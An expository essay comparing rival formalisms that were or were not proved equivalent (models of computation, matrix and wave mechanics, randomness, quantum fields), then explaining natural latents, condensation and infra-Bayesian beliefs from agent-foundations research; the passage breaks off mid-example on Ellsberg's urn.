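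The rival models of computation over the real numbers lacked a common target because they differed on what a machine receives as input. For randomness, nobody could collect agreed examples as Kleene collected calculable functions, because any sequence that a program can print fails all the definitions above. This may be partly why several definitions of randomness have survived.

Schrödinger disagreed with Born and Jordan about the field, but they all wanted to explain the same kind of phenomena. Schrödinger listed what a theory of the coupling between atoms and the field had to explain, including the natural width of spectral lines and the way atoms scatter light. The older quantum theory tried to explain the same spectra as its successors, and it got the oscillator's energies wrong. When rivals try to explain the same phenomena, one can be defeated as easily as both can agree, because one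 of them may turn out to be wrong.

### Encodings and how much they may do

Encoding helps explain these equivalences, though it can seem at first to be just part of what equivalence means. It can fail in one direction, as it does for real numbers, where a machine can turn an exact number into approximations but cannot turn approximations into an exact number. Definitions can also disagree when encoding is no obstacle. The definitions of randomness all concern sequences of 0s and 1s, so they need no encoding, but they still disagree.

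Whether two encodings match also depends on how powerful a translation we allow. To compare how hard it is to classify different kinds of mathematical object, set theorists first code the objects as infinite sequences. For example, they can code a group whose elements are the whole numbers by writing 1 for each triple a, b, c where a times b equals c, and 0 for every other triple. Chen describes Gao's Thesis, a conjecture that any two natural codings of the same objects are interchangeable. The logician Joel David Hamkins named it after the set theorist Su Gao, and in 2016 he asked for a counterexample. Chen knew of none in 2024.

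The translations permitted here, called Borel maps, can handle infinite objects because they can do much more than a program. They may depend on infinitely many digits at once, provided we can build them from simple tests in countably many stages. A Borel map can turn a real number's approximations by fractions into its decimal digits, but no program can do this for every real number. So the two ways of writing a real number are equivalent for a set theorist but not for a computer scientist. Allowing stronger translations makes more formalisms equivalent, but we learn less from each equivalence.

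### Resistance to enlargement

Many formalisms for computing functions on whole numbers are equivalent because there is an upper limit on what they can compute, and very little is needed to reach it. Kleene's normal form theorem works for any formalism in which a simple rule can check each step, so no such formalism goes beyond the recursive functions. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky studied machines with a few counters, which can add one to a counter, subtract one and test for zero. Three counters are enough to compute every recursive function. Two are enough if the machine receives n as 2ⁿ and gives its answer in the same form, though it cannot calculate 2ⁿ from n itself.

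Two formalisms can be equivalent without reaching the limit of computability. Programs in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions, set before the loop starts, compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. These two quite different descriptions agree, although neither covers Ackermann's function, which is computable. The limit explains why people who had not planned to agree did so. Someone who designs a formalism for calculation in general will probably include some form of unlimited search, and adding more routine operations after that does not extend what the formalism can compute.

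The word "routine" excludes a machine that can consult the answers to the halting problem. Such a machine computes more functions, but nobody regards it as following a routine. For real numbers, people disagree about which operations are acceptable. Adding eˣ enlarges the BSS model, and adding the step function enlarges computable analysis. Similarly, the fan functional enlarges Kleene's class of functionals at higher types. The class of computable whole-number functions resists enlargement only because people agree about what they may add, so this condition partly depends on having a fixed target.

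Similarly, in quantum mechanics, the Stone–von Neumann theorem shows that Weyl's relations have only one irreducible solution, up to unitary equivalence, for finitely many degrees of freedom. This uniqueness fails for a field, which has infinitely many.

### A common structure, found later

Von Neumann's Hilbert space explains why matrix and wave mechanics match, but the mathematics was about twenty years old by 1926. Blum and Jähnert describe the usual story, in which physicists only had to notice a connection between matrices and differential operators already in a well-known textbook by Richard Courant and Hilbert. They quote the historian Jürgen Renn's objection that, if this structure was there all along, it is "astounding" that it did nothing to guide either theory. In *Schrödinger and the genesis of wave mechanics*, Renn argues that neither the two theories' shared problems nor their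 common mathematics is enough to explain how they complemented each other. Blum and Jähnert look for the explanation in how both theories grew out of earlier work on atoms and radiation.

Renn's objection concerns how physicists came to find the equivalence. It doesn't count against Hilbert space as an explanation of why the equivalence holds.

In computability too, the axioms of Gandy, Sieg, and Dershowitz and Gurevich, which describe what all the definitions have in common, came more than forty years after the first equivalence proofs. But a common structure does not guarantee agreement. Computable analysis and a version of the BSS model both fit inside a larger model and still differ. The definitions of randomness also share a pattern, but they vary in how much the tester may compute, and each choice gives a different class of random sequences.

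### People who knew both formalisms

Gödel presented his definition of recursive functions in Princeton, where Church and Kleene were working on the lambda calculus. Chen (2026) reports in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* that Kleene recalled people immediately asking whether the definition covered every calculable function and whether it was equivalent to λ-definability. In quantum mechanics, Pauli had solved the hydrogen atom with matrix mechanics before he connected it to wave mechanics, and Schrödinger had studied the Göttingen papers on matrix mechanics.

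This helps to explain how fast the proofs came, but not why they were possible, because people who knew both formalisms were involved in the failures too. Braverman and Cook understood both models of real computation, and Schrödinger discussed Jordan's matrix field in print. Weyl, who was better equipped than almost anyone, had found no connection between the quantum theories by February 1926.

A related explanation is that the rivals started from similar ideas. Post and Turing worked independently, but both began by breaking a person's work on strings of symbols into the smallest possible steps, so it isn't surprising that their machines are almost identical. Kennedy quotes Sieg's similar point about Gödel, Church and the other logicians. But a shared origin doesn't always lead to agreement, since the rival accounts of the field disagreed even though they grew out of matrix and wave mechanics.

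### The conditions compared

"Before" and "after" in the table refer to the first proof of equivalence, where there was one.

| Condition | Functions on whole numbers | Matrix and wave mechanics | Computing with real numbers | Random sequences | Quantised and classical fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target fixed in advance | yes, before | yes, before | no | no | yes |
| Encoding in both directions | yes, before | yes, partly in the first proof and completely after | one direction only | not needed | none found |
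| Resists enlargement | yes, suspected before and confirmed after | yes, in the form of a uniqueness theorem, after | no | no | no |
| Common structure | yes, after | yes, recognised after | a larger model, but the two stay different | a common pattern, but the classes differ | no |
| People who knew both | yes, before | yes, before | yes | yes | yes |

Resistance to enlargement is the only condition that by itself separates the two successes from all three failures. A fixed target and a two-way encoding separate them only when combined. But five cases are too few to prove much, and someone who chose other cases might have found a different pattern.

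Equivalence is also hard to predict from resistance to enlargement, because the theorems that establish that resistance came late. But people can look for such resistance early. Before anyone had proved the λ-definable functions equivalent to another class, Kleene tried to use a diagonal argument to construct a computable function outside them. He learned more from failing than he would have from another successful example.

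### How the two agreements differ

Church, Kleene and Turing proved their definitions equivalent without changing them to do so. The definitions had changed earlier, but for other reasons. Church salvaged the lambda calculus from a logic that had turned out to be inconsistent, and Gödel tightened Herbrand's proposal so that a person could calculate the values of the functions it defined. Without Gödel's change, the equivalence would have failed.

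After the first proof, physicists changed both matrix and wave mechanics, partly by borrowing from one for the other. They had independent reasons for the most important changes, although these may look like adjustments made to get a theorem. Schrödinger's charge density, for example, conflicted with what detectors find. The compression definition of randomness is closer to such an adjustment, but it also fixed a real problem, since no sequence counted as random under the simpler version.

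The results also differ in what they equate. Two definitions of a class of functions are equivalent if they pick out the same functions, so we don't have to decide what else to compare. A physical theory contains states, laws of change, rules for measurement and perhaps a picture of what exists. Before proving two theories equivalent, we have to decide which of these must match, and much of the disagreement between Muller and his critics is about that decision.

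The timing shows the effect of this:

- Gödel gave his lectures in the spring of 1934, and the first equivalence proofs appeared in print in 1936.
- Turing submitted his paper in May 1936 and added the outline of an equivalence proof in August.
- Schrödinger sent off his first paper on wave mechanics in late January 1926 and finished his proof on 9 March, about six weeks later.
- A theorem for the whole of quantum mechanics took until about 1932.

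Schrödinger's proof that wave mechanics and matrix mechanics are equivalent was the quickest of these proofs and the least complete. His integrals gave physicists what they needed for calculation, but a complete proof had to wait until they understood what was missing. For computation over the real numbers, the Blum–Shub–Smale (BSS) model, introduced in 1989, is not equivalent to computable analysis.

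### Rivals that never merged

All of this rests on a biased sample. Textbooks retell the equivalence of matrix and wave mechanics because it succeeded, and anyone looking for rival formalisms will find it quickly. Fewer people know that the paper in which Schrödinger proved the equivalence also described the rivalry over the electromagnetic field, which ended differently.

Historians have contributed to the bias. Blum and Jähnert point out that histories of quantum mechanics usually treat radiation as an application and leave it to quantum field theory. Van der Waerden's influential anthology of early papers explicitly excluded quantum electrodynamics, the theory that eventually incorporated the matrix field. Readers of these histories see two theories becoming one because the part on which they differed has been left out.

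Definitions can also select for equivalence, as when we count a model of computation as general-purpose because it matches a Turing machine. Set theorists face a similar problem when they rank theories by consistency strength, which measures how much a theory assumes. The natural theories have so far fallen into a single order, but logicians can construct artificial ones that do not, and it is hard to say what makes a theory natural without appealing to that order.

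The philosopher Penelope Maddy has made a similar point about physics. Richard Feynman called it a "most remarkable coincidence" that the equations for many different physical situations look exactly the same. According to Chen, Maddy replied that this seems much less remarkable once we consider the history of the mathematics, how loosely people judge its success, and how readily they see patterns. Chen accepts that mathematicians often read too much into coincidences, but thinks they are right to pursue them because doing so tends to produce good mathematics, whether or not there is anything deeper behind the coincidences.

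Successful predictions are better evidence than a list of agreements compiled afterwards, because people commit to them before they know the result, which leaves less room for selection. Church's 1934 offer to Gödel and Post's 1936 expectation about his own formulation were both correct predictions. But both men were predicting agreement about functions on whole numbers, where a common target already existed.

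## Natural latents and condensation: two theories of concepts

Agent foundations has two formalisms with much the same aim, and theorems have connected them since March 2026. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed natural latents, and Sam Eisenstat developed condensation. Both theories represent a concept as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity included in a model to explain the observed ones, and both give information-theoretic conditions under which different agents will end up with the same concepts.

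### Entropy and conditional independence

In Claude Shannon's information theory, the entropy H(X) measures our uncertainty about a random quantity X. It is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the value that X takes. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, because log₂ 2 = 1. A flip of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a flip of a two-headed coin has 0.

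Entropy also measures how long a record has to be. Shannon proved that no code can record X in fewer than H(X) binary digits on average. In *Condensation*, a review of Eisenstat's theory, Demski (2025) gives the example of someone who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. If most of the visitors are starlings, she can save ink by naming the bird only when it is something else.

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains when we know X, and equals H(X, Y) − H(X). Let X be the roll of a fair die and Y be whether the roll is even. Then H(Y | X) is 0, because the roll determines whether it is even. H(X | Y) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because three equally likely rolls are still possible. In general, H(Y | X) is 0 exactly when Y is a function of X.

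Two quantities X and Y are independent if learning one gives no information about the other, in which case H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y). Otherwise H(X, Y) is smaller, and the difference is their mutual information.

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. We draw one without looking and flip it twice. Both flips are heads with probability 0.41, whereas independent flips would give 0.25. But for someone who knows which coin it is, the flips are independent, so we call them conditionally independent given the coin. The coin is a latent variable that explains all the dependence between the two flips.

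### Two models of the same data

Suppose Alice and Bob have watched the same data for so long that they assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe. Their models are then empirically equivalent but can still contain different latent variables, a difficulty that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised.

In practice, people and machines seem to agree on concepts fairly often. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before hearing it. Neural networks also seem to contain representations of concepts that humans recognise. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a mathematical guarantee of such agreement, so that Alice could know that her concepts translate into Bob's without inspecting his.

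According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would prefer a theory of what agents have in common that doesn't assume this. Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation doesn't yet reflect the difference, since it too gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct.

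### Natural latents

Suppose that the data consist of observables X₁, X₂ and so on up to Xₙ. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: the observables are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: each observable, on its own, determines Λ.

Mediation means Λ contains everything the observables share, and redundancy means it contains nothing else. If someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the bias mediates between the rolls, but we can't determine it from a single roll. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, since we can tell it from any small patch of the bicycle's frame, but knowing the colour doesn't make the patches independent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium satisfies both conditions if the observables are the detailed states of widely separated regions. We can determine the temperature from any one region, and once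 we know it, examining one region gives us no further information about another.

For a simpler example, let B, N₁ and N₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let X₁ = (B, N₁) and X₂ = (B, N₂). Then B is a natural latent, because we can read it from either observable and, given B, only the independent flips N₁ and N₂ remain.

The redundancy condition also has a weaker form. In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) call a latent weakly redundant if we can leave out any one observable and the others together still determine the latent. The weak and strong conditions are the same for two observables but can differ for three or more.

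The central theorem is that a latent that mediates determines every redundant latent. Suppose that Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that Λ′ is redundant, so we can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given Λ, anything we calculate from X₁ is independent of anything we calculate from X₂, so Λ′ is independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so once we know Λ, only one value of Λ′ is possible.

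So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that mediates, including Bob's. If Bob's is natural too, each is a function of the other, so the two are the same up to relabelling.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ as well. It must therefore be redundant, and since it also mediates, it must be natural. In the bit example, if Alice used X₁ as her latent and Bob used X₂, hers would not be a function of his, because X₂ does not determine N₁.

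The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observables and on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂. It also assumes that Bob's latent mediates. These assumptions are substantial, but they don't require Alice and Bob to agree about anything unobserved.

### Noise and approximation

Exact natural latents are rare. If Λ is redundant, some function of X₁ must always equal some function of X₂. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Any value of X₁ can occur with any value of X₂, so the only functions that always match are constants. X₁ and X₂ are correlated, so a constant doesn't mediate between them, and there is no exact natural latent.

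Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow errors, and their theorems hold approximately when the conditions do. With two observables, H(Λ′ | Λ) is at most the sum of three errors:

- the mutual information that X₁ and X₂ still have given Λ;
- H(Λ′ | X₁);
- H(Λ′ | X₂).

If we use X₁ as the latent for the noisy copy, H(X₁ | X₂) is about 0.47 bits, which is a large error for a latent of 1 bit. More data can reduce the error. In an example of Wentworth and Lorell's, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The median only records whether heads or tails came up more often. Carol can predict the first median from the second batch with an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, because she is unsure only when the coin is nearly fair.

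Given the bias, the two batches are independent. The theorem then implies that the bias leaves at most about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the median. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is fairly tight here.

### Condensation

Eisenstat set out condensation in a 2025 paper. Condensation aims to make it easy to answer questions about parts of a record, whereas data compression aims to make the whole record as short as possible. Demski compares condensation to an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimize the total amount of text in the notebooks fetched.

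Suppose questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained the equations, a visitor who asked about both subjects would get the same explanation twice. If a single notebook covered everything, a visitor who asked about one subject would also get material on the other. The best arrangement puts differential equations in a third notebook tagged with both subjects.

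In Eisenstat's theory the questions are the observables and the notebooks are latent variables. Each non-empty set of observables has one latent, which contributes to every observable in the set. For X₁ and X₂ the latents are Y₁, Y₂ and Y₁₂, and for three observables there are seven, though many may be constants. The only requirement is that the latents contributing to an observable together determine it.

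To find the conditioned score for a group of observables, we add up the entropies of all the latents that contribute to at least one of them, each conditional on all the latents whose sets strictly contain its own. For example, the score for X₁ alone is H(Y₁₂) + H(Y₁ | Y₁₂). We can use conditional entropies because a clerk who fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics always fetches the one on differential equations too, so the first doesn't need to repeat what is in the second. Demski also describes a simple score, which adds up the unconditional entropies.

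The score for a group can't be less than the group's joint entropy, since the latents fetched determine its observables. A condensation is perfect if every group's score equals its joint entropy. For X₁ = (B, N₁) and X₂ = (B, N₂), we can compare three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Score for X₁ | Score for X₂ | Score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y₁ = X₁, Y₂ = X₂, Y₁₂ constant | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Y₁₂ = (B, N₁, N₂), Y₁ and Y₂ constant | 3 | 3 | 3 |
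| Y₁₂ = B, Y₁ = N₁, Y₂ = N₂ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Joint entropy | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Without a shared latent, someone who asks about both observables has to read B twice. If everything is in the shared latent, someone who asks only about X₁ also has to read N₂. The only arrangement in the table with no waste puts only B in the shared latent, so condensation picks out the same bit as the natural latent condition.

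The score minus the joint entropy is the sum of two non-negative terms. The first is the uncertainty about the fetched latents that remains once the group's observables are known. The second measures the dependence between the latents that the latents above them don't explain. A condensation is therefore perfect exactly when both terms are zero for every group. This agrees with Eisenstat's own characterisation, in which each observable determines all the latents that contribute to it, and each latent depends directly only on the latents whose sets strictly contain its own.

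Gillen and Chiang work through a less artificial case with 36 points in the plane. The points fall into four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. Predicting each point from the ones before it gives a perfect score for all 36 points together but a bad one for the last point alone, because the prediction of that point depends on everything that went into the earlier ones. A neural network that turns a single random vector into all 36 points has a similar problem.

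A model with latents for the shape, the two group centres and the four cluster centres scores well on most groups of points. The scores aren't perfect because a single point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre. Good condensations exist when we can estimate the latents from one or a few observables.

### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat's agreement theorem applies when Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables. For any set of those observables, the collection of Alice's latents that contribute to every observable in the set determines the collection of Bob's latents that do, and vice versa.

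We can prove this for a set of two observables with the argument used for natural latents. Alice's condensation is perfect and all the latents in her collection contribute to both X₁ and X₂, so each observable alone determines them. Bob's latents that contribute to X₁ determine X₁, and those that contribute to X₂ determine X₂. His collection for the pair consists of the latents that appear on both lists, and given that collection, the rest of one list is independent of the rest of the other. Alice's collection is a function of each list, so Bob's collection must determine it. For larger sets, we can repeat the argument, adding one observable at a time.

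The theorem doesn't match the latents one by one. In the bit example, let M₁ be 0 if B and N₁ are equal and 1 if they differ. Alice could use Y₁ = N₁ and Bob could use Y₁ = M₁, and both would have perfect scores, even though M₁ is independent of N₁. But B and N₁ together determine M₁, and B and M₁ together determine N₁, so the collections for X₁ agree. The shared latents also agree, since both are B.

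Few condensations are perfect, so Eisenstat also proved a more general version. Information that Alice keeps in one latent may be partly in neighbouring latents in Bob's model. The general theorem therefore lets us choose a slightly larger collection of Bob's latents, and it bounds the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent. The bound grows with the dependence between Bob's latents that his hierarchy does not explain.

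### From one theory to the other

Eisenstat's paper noted that the two theories had similar motivations, but nobody had worked out the mathematical relationship before Gillen and Chiang published their theorems in a post on 4 March 2026. They wrote it at a research residency organised by PIBBSS and Iliad, which both support alignment research.

**From condensations to natural latents.** For any group of observables in a condensation, the collection of all latents that contribute to at least two of them is a weak natural latent. It mediates because each remaining latent contributes to at most one observable in the group, so nothing else connects the observables. It is weakly redundant because, when one observable is left out, each latent in the collection still contributes to one of the others, which reveals it. If every score is within ε of the joint entropy, the errors in mediation and in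 weak redundancy are both at most ε.

The result is a strong natural latent if the group has no lower-level structure, meaning that the latents that contribute to every member determine, at least approximately, those that contribute to only some members. In Gillen and Chiang's clustering data, four points from one cluster come close to meeting this condition, but two points from each of two clusters don't, because each pair shares a centre that the other pair lacks.

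**From natural latents to condensations.** Given a strong natural latent Λ, we can let Λ be the latent that contributes to every observable, let Yᵢ be the observable Xᵢ itself, and make all the other latents constant. The observables contain some information that is already in Λ, but this costs nothing because the score is conditional. The score for X₁ and X₂ together is

H(Λ) + H(X₁ | Λ) + H(X₂ | Λ).

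If the mediation error is at most ε, the last two terms add up to at most H(X₁, X₂ | Λ) + ε. Adding H(Λ) to H(X₁, X₂ | Λ) gives H(X₁, X₂) + H(Λ | X₁, X₂), which is at most H(X₁, X₂) + ε by redundancy. So the score is within 2ε of the joint entropy, with mediation and redundancy each contributing at most ε.

**From one agreement theorem to the other.** If Alice and Bob each have an exact natural latent for the same observables, we can turn both into perfect condensations in this way. By Eisenstat's theorem, their collections for the set of all the observables determine each other. No set of observables is larger, so each collection contains only the natural latent we started from. The two natural latents therefore determine each other, which is Wentworth and Lorell's result. In this sense, Gillen and Chiang regard the agreement theorem for natural latents as a special case of the one for condensation.

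This derivation covers only the case in which both latents are natural, but Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee also covers the case in which Bob's latent only mediates. The proof sketched above for pairs of observables covers that case too, because it requires the observables to reveal Alice's latents but not Bob's.

### Three bits shared in pairs

Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, and let

- X₁ = (A, B)
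- X₂ = (B, C)
- X₃ = (A, C)

There is a perfect condensation with Y₁₂ = B, Y₁₃ = A, Y₂₃ = C and every other latent constant. A question about X₁ requires Y₁₂ and Y₁₃, which together have 2 bits of entropy, the same as X₁. A question about any two observables, or all three, requires all three latents, which together have 3 bits of entropy, the same as the joint entropy of those observables.

No strong natural latent exists over all three observables, because it would have to be a function of each one. X₁ and X₂ have only B in common, so it would have to be a function of B. Since X₃ is independent of B, it could only be a constant. But a constant doesn't mediate, since X₁ and X₂ share B. The triple (A, B, C) is a weak natural latent, and any two observables determine it. But it contains all the data, so it doesn't separate any concepts.

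We can still find the three bits with natural latents by looking at two observables at a time. B is a strong natural latent over X₁ and X₂, A is one over X₁ and X₃, and C is one over X₂ and X₃. This works for any perfect condensation, because weak and strong natural latents are the same for a pair of observables. The method also extends to larger sets. The collection of latents that contribute to all three of X₁, X₂ and X₃ is a natural latent over two other natural latents, the one for X₁ and X₂ and the one for X₁ and X₃. So in the exact case, repeated use of natural latents recovers every collection that the agreement theorem compares.

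This makes the theories closer than the phrase "special case" suggests. A single natural latent corresponds to a very simple condensation, but a system of natural latents can describe a complicated one. The recovery is exact only if the condensation is perfect; otherwise errors accumulate with each step.

Weak natural latents can also exist where perfect condensations do not. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Any two of these observables determine the third, but each pair is independent. In a perfect condensation, a latent that contributes to two observables must be a function of each of them, so here it must be constant. Each observable therefore needs its own 1 bit of latent information, which makes the score for all three observables 3 bits, while their joint entropy is only 2 bits. The pair (X₁, X₂) is still a weak natural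 latent, since any two observables determine it and it determines all three.

### Demski's reservations

Demski thinks condensation could help researchers interpret machine-learning models. They might treat a neural network's internal activations as the observables and condense them into features that people can understand. But he has several doubts about whether condensation is a general theory of interpretability.

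Good condensations don't always exist. Shannon's lower bound on the length of a record is useful because actual codes come very close to it. With condensation, even the best arrangement may be far from the bound. Demski traces this to interaction information, a measure of how much three variables all share, which can be negative. A standard example is three bits, each of which depends on the other two.

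Another problem is that a flip of a biased coin has less than 1 bit of entropy, but a written record of one flip takes a whole binary digit. Compression avoids this by encoding many flips together, which is the kind of mixing that condensation is meant to prevent.

Gillen ran into the same difficulty in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, which replaces random variables with programs and strings of text. A main program prints the data using a list of strings. The score for part of the data is the total length of the strings left after we delete as many as we can while still printing that part correctly. For an image of two red squares, we would like one string for the idea of a red square, one for each particular square, and one for the background. This works well enough, but the method handles a random sequence in which 70% of the digits are 1s poorly. Every string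 is at least one digit long, so we must either ignore the 70% or store the digits in groups, which raises the score for any single digit. Gillen mentions a possibly unfinished fix by Eisenstat, in which the main program would assign probabilities to the other strings. Each string would then add log₂(1/p) to the score, where p is its probability, and this amount can be less than 1.

Demski also doubts that condensation is a good model of thinking. It measures how much information must be retrieved, but not how much computation is needed. The tags seem artificial to him too. Eisenstat's results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag, and Demski finds these assumptions hard to justify except by the results they lead to. If the clerks could choose what to fetch, it would be best to write out a separate answer to every possible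 question, and there would be no shared concepts. Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval, which would discourage this duplication. He thinks the trade-off between the two might give a theory of abstraction somewhat like condensation.

The point about tags is the most serious for the agreement theorem. The theorem shows that agents who organise information in this way will agree, and minds plausibly have some need to find information quickly. But in Demski's variation, a small change in how retrieval works can remove the reason to form shared concepts, so we can't yet tell how much of the agreement depends on the details of the model.

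### After the linking theorems

Gillen and Chiang wrote that Chiang had more results on the relationship, which they hoped to publish separately. Chiang posts as Daniel C, and his list of posts contained no sequel as of mid-June 2026.

Since then Eisenstat has worked on the gap between perfect condensations and realistic ones. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes "almost perfect" condensations, which must satisfy three conditions:

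- There are not too many latents.
- We can nearly recover a latent from any group of observables that includes enough of those to which it contributes.
- The latents are nearly independent of each other once we take into account those that contribute to larger sets.

He gives the example of drawing many dice of random bias from a bag, where each observable is the sum of rolls of two of them and the latents are the biases. One sum reveals very little about either bias, so the conditioned score for a single observable is far from its entropy. Many sums together reveal the biases well, so with suitable numbers of dice and rolls this is an almost perfect condensation. The example also shows that the new conditions are looser than requiring a low score for every group, since that would mean each observable nearly determines all its latents on its own.

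Eisenstat expects the degree of agreement to depend on how well separated the latents are, which means how much the sets of observables they contribute to differ:

| Well separated | What Alice and Bob can translate |
|---|---|
| Both condensations | their latents match one to one, and each nearly determines its partner |
| Only Alice's | each of her latents matches a bundle of Bob's |
| Neither | a small set of one person's latents nearly determines each latent of the other's |

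He writes that such theorems can be proved, but he gives no formal statements or proofs, and he says that good examples are lacking.

A random walk illustrates the weakest kind of agreement. At each moment a walker steps left or right at random, and the observables are the walker's positions. Alice could use the position halfway through as her top latent, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Bob could divide the time at other points. Given the position at any of the times Alice or Bob chose, the parts of the walk before and after that time are independent. But Bob may not have chosen the halfway point, in which case none of his latents corresponds to Alice's top latent, though he can estimate it quite well from a few of them.

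Eisenstat asks whether this is the best agreement we can hope for in such cases. He has the same question about the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists use to study phase transitions. Near the critical temperature, the grid has patches of every size within larger patches, and physicists describe it with averages over blocks of magnets. They can choose these averages in several ways, and Eisenstat asks what his theorem implies about how the choices are related.

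## Alignment formalisms and older mathematics

Natural latents and condensation both came out of alignment research. Theorems connect two other alignment formalisms, infra-Bayesianism and factored space models, to mathematics from outside the field. Infra-Bayesianism extends the theory of imprecise probability, and factored space models extend causal graphs.

### Beliefs as sets of distributions

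A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees that it will learn assume that one of its hypotheses is true, but the true description of the world may be too complicated for the agent to consider. AXRP (2021), a podcast on alignment research, describes this as one of two problems that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address. The other is that the environment might be able to simulate the agent and respond to what the agent will do.

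An infra-Bayesian agent can have beliefs about some things without assigning probabilities to others. Suppose every second digit of a sequence is 0, and the others come from a calculation too long for the agent to carry out. The agent's belief can be the set of all probability distributions under which every second digit is 0, which leaves the other digits unconstrained. For each option, the agent finds the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set, and it chooses the option for which this value is highest. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected result is at least as good as this value.

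Suppose an agent believes only that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, and it has to decide whether to take an umbrella.

| Option | Value if it rains | Value if it is dry | Expected value at 0.3 | Expected value at 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The agent takes the umbrella. We only need to check the two ends of the range, because the expected value changes steadily between them.

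### The duality

Let a bet be any rule f that gives each outcome a payoff between 0 and 1, and let h(f) be its worst-case expected value over the set of distributions. The set determines h, and by the duality theorem the set can be recovered from h.

In the rain example, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains has a worst-case value of 0.3, so no distribution in the set gives rain a probability below 0.3. A ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry has a worst-case value of 0.4, so no distribution gives dry weather less than 0.4, or rain more than 0.6. Together, the two values recover the range from 0.3 to 0.6. With more outcomes we need more bets, but the method is the same. A distribution belongs to the set if its expected value for every bet f is at least h(f).

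This works only if the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. An agent that considered only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.6 would give every bet the same worst-case value as an agent that also considered every probability between them. No bet can distinguish the two beliefs, so the theory treats them as the same and represents both by the larger set.

The rule h also has a recognisable shape:

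- It never gives a lower value to a bet that pays at least as much in every outcome.
- It gives 0 to the bet that always pays 0, and 1 to the bet that always pays 1.
- Small changes in the payoffs change it only slightly.
- It is concave, which means that a mixture of two bets is worth at least the average of their values.

A mixture of half the rain ticket and half the dry ticket pays 0.5 whatever happens, so its value is 0.5. The average of the two tickets' separate values is only 0.35. For an agent with a single probability distribution, the value of a mixture always equals the average of the separate values.

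Kosoy and Appel proved that every rule with these four properties comes from exactly one infradistribution, their generalised kind of belief, and that every infradistribution gives such a rule. A convex set of probability distributions is the simplest kind of infradistribution. This correspondence has been useful in their proofs, because some arguments that take pages for sets take a few lines for the rule h.

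### Imprecise probability

The sets, the worst-case values and the simplest version of the duality are older than infra-Bayesianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the motivation for the sets was that ordinary probability theory requires too much precision. Someone might give a probability of 0.75 to four degrees of global warming by 2080, but could hardly explain why it shouldn't be 0.75001. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with the name "credal set" for a closed convex set of distributions that represents a belief, and the statistician Peter Walley with a general theory based on such sets.

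In that theory, h(f) is a price. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes how the theory replaces the single fair price of a bet with two bounds, the highest price at which the agent would buy the bet and the lowest at which it would sell it. The agent in our example would pay up to 0.3 for the rain ticket but would not sell one for less than 0.6. *Regularized e-processes* (2024) gives the standard names for these bounds, lower and upper previsions.

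Kosoy and Appel came up with the idea of representing beliefs by sets of probability distributions, known as credal sets, before they learned about imprecise probability. Their online sequence *Infra-Bayesianism* now presents the theory as building on that field. Appel has also said that the basic theorems about infradistributions are elementary and that someone had probably already proved them, in more general form, in convex analysis. The fact that Kosoy and Appel arrived at credal sets independently is some evidence that these sets are a natural way to represent incomplete beliefs, but it gives little support to the new parts of the theory.

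The main new part concerns updating. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions, as in a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. Someone draws a ball, and the agent must choose between ticket A, which pays 1 for red or yellow, and ticket B, which pays 1 for black or yellow. Let k be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the probability of yellow is 2/3 − k.

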